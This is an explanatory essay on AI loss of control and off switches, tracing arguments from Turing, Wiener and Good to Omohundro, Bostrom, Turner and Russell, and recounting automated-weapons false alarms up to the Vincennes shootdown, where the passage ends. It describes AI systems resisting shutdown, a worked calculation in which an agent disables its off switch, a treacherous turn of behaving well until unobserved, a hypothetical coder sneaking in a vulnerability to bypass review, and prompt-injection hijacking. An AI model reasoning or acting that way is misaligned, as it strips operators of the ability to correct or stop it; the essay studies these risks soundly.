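# Whether an AI System Could Turn Against Its Operators, and Whether It Could Still Be Switched Off

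## What the question asks: goals, operators and off switches

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed human judgement, and armed forces, companies and private individuals now use it. A common worry is whether a military AI could become sentient and turn on the people who run it, and whether anyone could stop it. In Defense News' *The future of AI-driven military tech* (2024), an Air Force expert discusses whether the technology will turn on its creators and how likely it is to become "sentient". Researchers and governments call the worst version of this worry "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

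The popular question combines three questions, which can have different answers. Does the system pursue a goal its operators did not intend? Would it act against them to achieve that goal? Could they still stop it? An operator here is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and has the right to direct and stop it, such as an air force or a software company.

A missile that nobody can recall after launch may still be doing exactly what its crew wanted. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developer wanted candour has an aim nobody intended, but the developer can withdraw it at any time. The scenario in films requires a system that has an unintended goal, acts against its operators and can't be switched off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates the conditions for a loss of control. A system would need capabilities that can undermine human control, a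 propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm.

### Why consciousness is a separate matter

A machine does not need an inner life to be dangerous. The words "sentient" and "self-actualise", a popular term for an AI coming to act on goals of its own, suggest that a machine acquires a will by acquiring an inner life. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that separates danger from consciousness. Suppose you analyse a program and conclude that running it will destroy the human race. If someone then told you that the program would also be conscious when it ran, your prediction would not change.

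VanRullen thinks people misjudge the danger because they confuse consciousness, the felt side of experience, with intelligence, which AI researchers define roughly as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The danger grows with intelligence. VanRullen allows that consciousness might matter indirectly in two ways. A conscious machine might feel empathy and so be safer than an unconscious one. Or the computations that produce consciousness might be necessary for very advanced intelligence, so that the two would arrive together. Both ideas are speculative, and neither makes consciousness itself the source of the threat.

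The word "awareness" causes similar trouble. Researchers say a model has situational awareness when it can report facts about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. The term describes only behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a system with no experience could still behave well when observed and badly when not. An operator would have the same problem whether or not the system had experiences.

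### What a goal is

The question applies only to a machine that has a goal. In 1890 the American psychologist William James explained what having a goal means with a comparison that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card blocks them they press against it and stay there. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them he climbs it or finds another way round. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". A goal in this sense is a stable tendency to steer towards an outcome by varied means. This matters for the off switch because it may be one of the obstacles that a machine with a goal tries to get around.

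Researchers have tried to measure this tendency in language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. The difficulty is that a model can fail at a task through lack of skill or through failing to apply the skill it has, and only the latter tells us about goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this score:

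goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model does everything it is capable of towards the goal it has been given, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task set by Everitt and colleagues, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could take as many measurements as it liked, but they were imprecise. With four blocks to choose from, a random pick gives 15 centimetres on average and a perfect pick gives 17, so a model that could measure perfectly but averaged 16 would score one half. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. They often took too few measurements, although they estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task. Urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.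 Those models are now old, so their scores matter less than the finding that having a goal is a matter of degree.

A later experiment, reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), provides similar evidence. The agent kept to its goal when the researchers rearranged its surroundings without making the task harder, but it was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

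Some researchers doubt that AI systems should be described as having goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well an observer's model of the system fits it. That may well be right as philosophy, but the description "it is trying to reach X" is still useful to an operator if it correctly predicts what the system will do when something gets in its way.

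*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models "as such" have no autonomous goals, and that the standard arguments for catastrophe do not carry over to intelligence in the real world. Even *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which is much more pessimistic, does not count a model as goal-directed if it has only learned to imitate human text. It does count a chess program, because the program prefers winning to losing. The qualifier "as such" matters because developers rarely stop at imitation, and further training may give a model goals.

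### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, whose varying strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others.

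Training produces the model, which is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. The file does not list the model's goals, and researchers still understand the inner workings of such networks poorly.

A bare model takes an input, produces an output and stops. A developer can turn it into an agent by adding software that supplies tools and memory. An agent plans and takes actions over many steps without a person approving each one. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The tools might be a web browser and a code editor or, in a military system, a radar feed and the controls of a drone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares leading definitions of an agent, all of which include the pursuit of goals. More capable agents can pursue more complex goals,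 breaking them into parts and changing strategy as circumstances change.

A person usually gives an agent its goal in ordinary language, but training may already have instilled a different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same rewards during training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

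An unintended goal can also come from a flawed reward. In another experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right, but no more likely to be right. A system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its operators intended, whether or not that goal is sinister.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how the same process could become dangerous. An AI programmer is rewarded according to how many of its code changes go into use. It learns to get changes into use, which for a long time looks the same as writing good code. Its developers are satisfied, so they give it more permissions and check it less. It then slips in a vulnerability that lets it bypass review. The scenario depends on the AI learning a long-term goal. As of April 2025, the researchers had seen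 examples of misgeneralised goals, but none that were long-term, and they rated that step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

### Four things that look alike from outside

Suppose a military drone attacks its own side. At least four quite different things could have happened, though people will say that the AI turned on its operators.

An AI system that fires on friendly troops may have malfunctioned, perhaps because a sensor failed, or nobody may have told it that the troops had moved. The DeepMind researchers call the second case a mistake, meaning that the system caused harm because it lacked certain facts. They consider severe harm from mistakes fairly implausible in most settings, but not in military ones, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push armed forces to deploy systems despite the risks.

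A person may have misused the system, in which case it works as designed and the bad intention is human. Making the system more obedient doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. For example, a drone that follows orders will also follow the orders of a rogue commander. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

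An enemy may have taken over the system. If it is an agent built on a language model, an attacker can do this without breaking into the operator's computers, by planting instructions in a website or database that the agent will read. The agent may then follow those instructions against its user's wishes. This technique is called prompt injection, and when it works, the operators lose control to somebody else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition of loss of control, which requires that the system be outside *anyone's* control, so a hijacked drone would not qualify.

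Alternatively, the system may have been misaligned and acting on its own, which is the only case that fits the popular fear. The DeepMind researchers classify harm as misalignment rather than a mistake when it is explained by something about the system or its training, such as a bad reward or an unwanted internal goal, that would in principle have allowed one to predict it. The distinction matters in practice because better information and greater ability tend to fix mistakes, while greater ability may just make a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong thing.

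Real incidents can mix these cases. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights. But the remedies differ, so it helps to identify which case one is facing. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from the research centre CSET, gives the example of a malicious customer using a commercial model, whom the company can block by closing an account or filtering an internet address. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without the company noticing may take several broader measures at once, coordinated by several organisations.

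### What "off" can mean

An off switch is any means by which people can reliably stop an AI system. Legislators and journalists usually call it a "kill switch". The idea comes from industrial safety, where emergency systems halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. "In a factory, it's one big switch," Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Scientific American in September 2026 (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). For AI, Nitzberg called it more of an aspiration than a reality.

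The factory switch works well because a stamping press is in one place and has one power supply, but "switching off" software can refer to at least four actions.

The mildest way to switch off an AI system is to end one process, the run of the program that is causing trouble. The weights remain on disk, and any other copy keeps running. An operator can instead cut the system's access by revoking its passwords, network connection or permission to use certain tools. The model may go on computing, but it can no longer do much. Cutting the power stops the model and whatever else was running on the same machines, and the damage depends on how much is disconnected. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting a whole data centre. For an aircraft in flight, losing power is itself an emergency. None of these three actions prevents someone from restarting the model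 later. To prevent that, people would have to find and delete every copy of the weights.

Whether an AI system "has an off switch" depends on which of these one means and on how widely the system has spread. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial technically: "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing". Nitzberg suggested building the switch into the chips, so that they stop unless they keep receiving a permission signal. This is one of several options, all of which have difficulties. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks it is a mistake to picture a single switch, because so many interconnected technologies are involved.

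Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They observe that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a more important one. For example, an air force that cannot recall a drone has lost control of the drone, but if it can clear the area below in time, it may still achieve its most important goal, preventing deaths.

The last kind of "off" is so hard because models can be copied. While the only copies of a model are on its developer's own servers, deleting them all is at least conceivable. But some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that neither they nor any government can recall them.

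## 1951 to 2021: Why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off

Copies make an AI system hard to switch off even if the system doesn't resist, and resistance would make it harder. Writers have argued since the early 1950s about whether a machine would resist. The reason most researchers now give for why it might doesn't depend on a survival instinct or a wish for power, and it took more than fifty years to be stated clearly.

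### Turing's power switch

In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing assumed here that turning off the power might work. He was troubled by the humiliation of being surpassed, which he compared with the prospect that pigs or rats might one day overtake us.

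Turing went further in another talk from about the same time. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes it in a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI. Once machines could think, Turing said, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect them to take control. He observed that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These advantages might explain how machines would get ahead, but not why they would seek control or how they would respond to an attempt to switch them off.

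People still disagree about how seriously Turing meant these predictions. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, dismissed them in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". A 2018 Oxford University Press blog post presents Turing as "a voice of sanity" who thought the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote". Turing's full phrase in the radio talk was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that the danger was certainly something that could cause anxiety. He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

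### Wiener's fast machines and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with its operation. He cited a machine that played checkers (draughts). It adjusted its strategy based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat the person who had programmed it.

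Wiener worried that people might lack the time and information to stop a machine. They have to see what it is doing, understand that something is going wrong, and then act. Wiener compared an operator without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he can't stand up because he receives no signals about his body's position. If a machine handles data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Even with a working off switch, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

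Wiener also thought that learning machines might well come to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" that sacrificed national survival. Wiener was describing the problem of the flawed reward decades before anyone trained a language model. He wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

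Only one passage in the article comes close to suggesting that a machine might resist. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master. But the philosopher had his own reasons for wanting his way, and Wiener did not say how a machine would acquire any.

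Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had pioneered the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. He wrote that "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out that has not gone in, barring the occasional malfunction (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). The version quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the jab "Wiener to the contrary". According to Samuel, the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

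Samuel held to this view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Fortune magazine that machines would one day modify their own rules and design more powerful machines, but he insisted that they could do so only after people had shown them how, which would keep people in control (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). He allowed one possible exception, a machine modelled on the brain, with artificial neurons whose connections grow stronger after successful responses, which in theory might act independently of people. He guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

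In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will.

Samuel was right that no machine of his day had a will, and right to look for the source of a bad aim in people's instructions. But his refutation doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which also has no will and does exactly what its program specifies, yet still bankrupts its owner. His argument is also weaker now because developers train networks of artificial neurons instead of writing out rules. That is closer to his exception than to his checkers program, although nobody has copied a brain.

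Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he wrote of "subsidiary intentions." A machine could derive from its instructions an aim that the programmer never thought of and would have forbidden, such as staying switched on.

### Good's docile machine, and Colossus

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser dates Good's first version of the argument to 1959.

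Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often omit this condition. The condition is odd because the operators would depend on the machine's own advice to control it, and they would have no reason to trust that advice if the machine was not docile.

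In an earlier essay, Good (1962) suggested that a "selfish" machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace itself. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Later in life he lost his optimism. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, writing of himself in the third person, suspects that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

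After stating his condition, Good remarked that people seldom made the point outside science fiction. He added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

The popular military version of the fear comes from fiction of the same period. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. In the film the computer has its own nuclear reactor, so nobody outside can cut its power. It links up with its Soviet counterpart, launches a missile when the two governments break the link, and has the programmers who try to overload it executed. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) places the film and Wiener's article in a decade when people came to see machines as a threat to human existence. Two parts of the story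 are more realistic than the computer waking up, which is what viewers tend to remember. Colossus pursues the task its builders gave it, which was to prevent war, and the builders themselves made it impossible to switch off so that no enemy could disable it.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's two theses

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine with an ordinary task would resist being shut down, which none of the writers above had done. The paper begins with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even this robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

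The argument starts from a system that has a goal, predicts the results of its possible actions, and picks the action that best serves the goal. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess, for example, can work out that it will win no more games if someone switches it off. Preventing the shutdown therefore serves its goal better than permitting it, unless prevention takes too many resources or the goal itself penalizes it. The robot can reach this conclusion without fearing death or being programmed to protect itself.

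Similar reasoning would give the robot a reason to seek more computing power, which would help it find better moves, and money, which would buy more computing power. It would also have a reason to protect its goal, because a future version of itself that cared about something else would win fewer games. An operator who wanted to correct the robot instead of stopping it could therefore meet the same resistance. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. People who quote him as saying that every advanced AI must fight for its life leave out that condition.

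The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. If this is right, a machine would not necessarily become wise or kind as it became more intelligent, and a brilliant machine might have no final goal except winning at chess.

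According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims, called instrumental goals, are useful for so many final goals and in so many situations that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Money is a human example, since it helps both a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants a yacht. For machines, Bostrom lists preserving themselves, keeping their present goals, improving their thinking, improving their technology and acquiring more resources.

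Bostrom noted that an agent might not value its own survival for its own sake, and could accept its own end if a copy or successor would carry on with the same goal. This should not reassure operators. Such a system might let people switch off one copy without resistance because it expected another to finish the work.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added the idea of a "treacherous turn". A system that is still weak, and that expects its operators to shut it down if it misbehaves, has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. If so, good behaviour during testing does little to prove that a system is safe. The idea is hard to test, because an obedient system and a patient, treacherous one behave the same way until the treacherous one acts, so almost any record of good behaviour is compatible with it. It gives operators a reason to look for evidence other than behaviour,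 such as what goes on inside the network, but it doesn't show how likely treachery is.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how the incentive arises. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if somebody shuts it down first, which has a 10% chance of happening. The agent can disable the off switch, but the time and effort would lower its score by half a point.

If the agent leaves the switch alone, it finishes nine times out of ten, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish, and its score is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. An agent that picks the option with the higher expected score therefore disables the switch.

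More generally, let V be the value of the task, p the chance of a shutdown and c the cost of disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone yields (1 − p) × V, and disabling it yields V − c. Disabling pays whenever c is less than p × V, which in this example means whenever it costs less than 1 point. Small changes to the numbers can reverse the choice:

| Situation | Leave the switch | Disable the switch | Higher score |
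|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown chance 10%, cost 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | Disable |
| Shutdown chance 3%, cost 0.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 | Leave |
| Shutdown chance 10%, cost 1.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 | Leave |
| Shutdown chance 10%, cost 0.5, and one attempt in five fails and leads to shutdown | 9.0 | 7.5 | Leave |

The last row shows that operators can guard the switch well enough to make tampering a bad bet. The agent then behaves exactly as they would like, but only because of the odds. If it becomes better at tampering, so that only one attempt in fifty fails, disabling the switch yields 9.3 points and the agent's choice flips, although its goal has not changed. Raising the task's value from 10 points to 100 has a similar effect, making it worthwhile to disable the switch whenever the deduction for doing so is below 10 points.

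The example holds only if the agent knows that the switch exists, can disable it, and can predict the consequences reasonably well. The agent's scoring must also count a shutdown simply as a failure and include no penalty for tampering. Designers can change both of these scoring rules, and since 2015 researchers have proposed several ways to do so, each with its own problems.

### Turner's theorem

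Bostrom's claim that "a wide range" of goals would lead to the same behaviour was informal. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli formalised it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

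In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. Behind the first, it is switched off permanently. Behind the second, it can choose among three other lasting outcomes. Each of the four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1, and each is equally likely to have the highest, so being switched off is the best outcome a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of cases, an agent that cares about the long run will avoid being switched off. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, it would avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

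The theorem does not depend on this particular way of drawing the numbers. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward falls on something other than "off". Turner and colleagues proved that the same kind of symmetry exists in many environments where people can shut an agent down or destroy it. In those environments, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. They call this seeking power, where "power" means the ability to achieve a range of goals and does not imply a desire to rule over anyone.

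This is a good answer to people who think that only a malicious goal could make a machine avoid shutdown, because in the theorem's setting an agent needs an unusual goal to accept shutdown. But a result about most reward functions may not hold for most systems that people will build, since engineers don't choose rewards at random and can deliberately pick one of the exceptions. In the small case, the agent also gives up nothing to avoid shutdown, since it only has to pick a different door. The case therefore does not show that the agent would accept a loss to disable a switch, let alone attack the person holding it.

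The assumption of optimal behaviour is even more doubtful. An optimal agent finds the best possible policy for its reward function, however hard it is to find. Training is much messier, and the resulting model may not be trying to maximise reward at all, as with the agent that ignored the moved coin.

Turner later made this point himself. His essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that reward shapes how a network makes decisions but does not automatically become the network's goal. He has since warned against treating the 2021 theorem as evidence about the systems that training produces. His 2022 follow-up with Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision-making process that people can redirect towards many different outcomes by changing its settings, but someone must still show that a given training method fits that description.

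The mathematics is sound, and its bearing on a particular language model is an empirical question. Researchers have since tested such models directly.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Many scientists thought this reasoning was misguided. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that it confuses intelligence with motivation. In his view, humans often combine intelligence with a hunger for power because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A machine designed by engineers did not evolve that way.

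The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article. They wrote that intelligence by itself does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. LeCun liked to cite the orangutan, which is very intelligent but largely solitary and shows little interest in ruling others. Evolution gave animals an instinct to survive, and it gave some social species an instinct to climb a hierarchy. In their view, an AI system would have neither instinct unless someone built it in. Zador and LeCun worried more about people using AI as a weapon and about the jobs it might destroy.

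Pinker's argument refutes the film version, in which a machine wakes up and resents its makers. It is much weaker against Omohundro and Bostrom, whose arguments don't depend on resentment. Pinker's main premise, that goals are separate from intelligence, is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It follows from this premise that a clever machine need not want power, as Pinker concludes, and also that it need not want anything people would approve of, as Bostrom concludes.

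The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known reply in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines a robot whose owner asks it to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it has a reason to stay switched on: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Russell and LeCun argued the point publicly on Facebook in October 2019. Russell described a toy model in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has a small chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that would switch off the person. The optimal solution is for the agent to press the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, which is correct given his assumptions. His model is the worked example above with the penalty for tampering set to zero.

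LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but replied that the model mattered only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it such an objective with no safeguards. He said engineers would include terms in the objective that ruled out harmful behaviour, and would add more when something unforeseen went wrong, much as societies use laws to restrain people. If a machine still became harmful, he argued, a second machine built only to stop it would have the advantage, because specialised systems beat general ones.

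This is the sceptics' best argument, because it concerns what engineers will do rather than what machines are like. Most technologies have become safer in roughly the way LeCun describes. This process works best when failures are small enough to learn from and the operators can still change the objective afterwards. A system that protects its present goal would threaten the second condition. Russell also doubts that prohibitions can hold against a system cleverer than the people who write them. In *Human Compatible* he compares them with tax law, which governments have patched for centuries while taxpayers with a strong incentive keep finding loopholes.

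LeCun's safeguards amount to changing how the robot's actions are scored. If the coffee robot loses 50 points for tampering with the switch, it will leave the switch alone, provided that the designers' definition of tampering covers every way the robot might prevent a shutdown. A rule against touching the switch, for example, would not cover locking the door to the room where the switch is.

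## 1979 to 2012: Automated weapons that went wrong, and how they were stopped

Unlike the coffee robot, the weapons and warning computers that armed forces used between 1979 and 2012 had no reason to protect their off switches. They followed fixed rules and could not have worked out that staying switched on would serve some goal. People still had trouble stopping them, so their record shows how much of the problem would remain even if no machine ever resisted being switched off.

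### False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, showed a mass missile attack. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning system. The officers on duty had little time to find this out. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could take less, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater.

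*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relayed Defence Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident to the president's national security adviser. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but neither the satellites nor the radars built to detect them had picked up anything. Brown wrote that officers at other command posts had noticed within a minute that something was wrong. Officials judged the attack false in under six minutes, but the alarm still sent up fighters and the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war.

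Other sources give different times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says NORAD realised and corrected the error in three minutes. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The Archive's account is hard to reconcile with Brown's. His memo also supplied reassuring points for Congress and allies, so his figure may be flattering.

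The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip, which cost 46 cents according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to President Carter. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

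Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual because they received their data by another route, and its staff could not see what NORAD was sending to everyone else.

It took longer to stand down than to spot the mistake. The bomber alert lasted about half an hour. The emergency procedure was still running, so a command aircraft in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later the fault recurred, an automatic check installed to catch it failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

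Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people had corrected the machine. They were less sure that the same people could have handled a real attack that began with false data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a genuine one. One remedy was to tell the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to check NORAD's messages against the sensors' own data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. In these incidents, people stopped the machine by declining to act on its reports, which was possible because the warning computers could not launch anything themselves.

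On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when its computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, ground radar had confirmed nothing, and five missiles seemed too few to start a nuclear war. Investigators later blamed the error on sunlight reflected from clouds.

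Petrov said afterwards that he had been only about half sure. His job was to advise the people who could launch a counterattack. He had no authority to launch one himself, though he is sometimes credited with refusing to. The story rests largely on his recollections and those of his former commander, so its finer details are less certain than those of the American alarms.

### Perimeter, a system built to outlast its commanders

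Soviet planners also feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could order a response, so the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West. According to Hoffman and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, leaders were meant to activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, authority to retaliate would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the nuclear missiles below.

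The command rockets are well documented. The Soviet Union tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service soon afterwards. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said it was still on duty.

Sources disagree about how much Perimeter could do without people. Hoffman reports that the designers considered a fully automatic version and that the Soviet leadership rejected it, leaving the final step to the bunker crew. Some popular accounts describe a machine that would fire by itself. The evidence for a crew is stronger, but outsiders cannot inspect the present system. It is also unclear how free the crew would be to refuse once all the conditions were met.

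Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so they could wait out an alarm like Petrov's. This argument is serious, but it depends on the system never mistaking a breakdown in communications during a crisis for the death of the government. Losing contact with commanders is a good reason to stop most weapons, but it was one of Perimeter's conditions for retaliating.

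### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computer system that tracked aircraft and helped the crew fight them. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not neatly support the common use of the accident as a warning about trusting computers too much.

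Captain Will Rogers, not Aegis, decided to shoot, and he turned the firing key. He made the decision 7 minutes and 5 seconds after the ship first detected the airliner, and he had known of a possible threat for only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment around the control room.

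The trouble began when a crewman's equipment briefly picked up a military identification code. The equipment was probably still monitoring the airport, where a military aircraft may have been on the ground, but the crewman attributed the code to the airliner and announced that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The main computer recorded only a civilian code from the airliner. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

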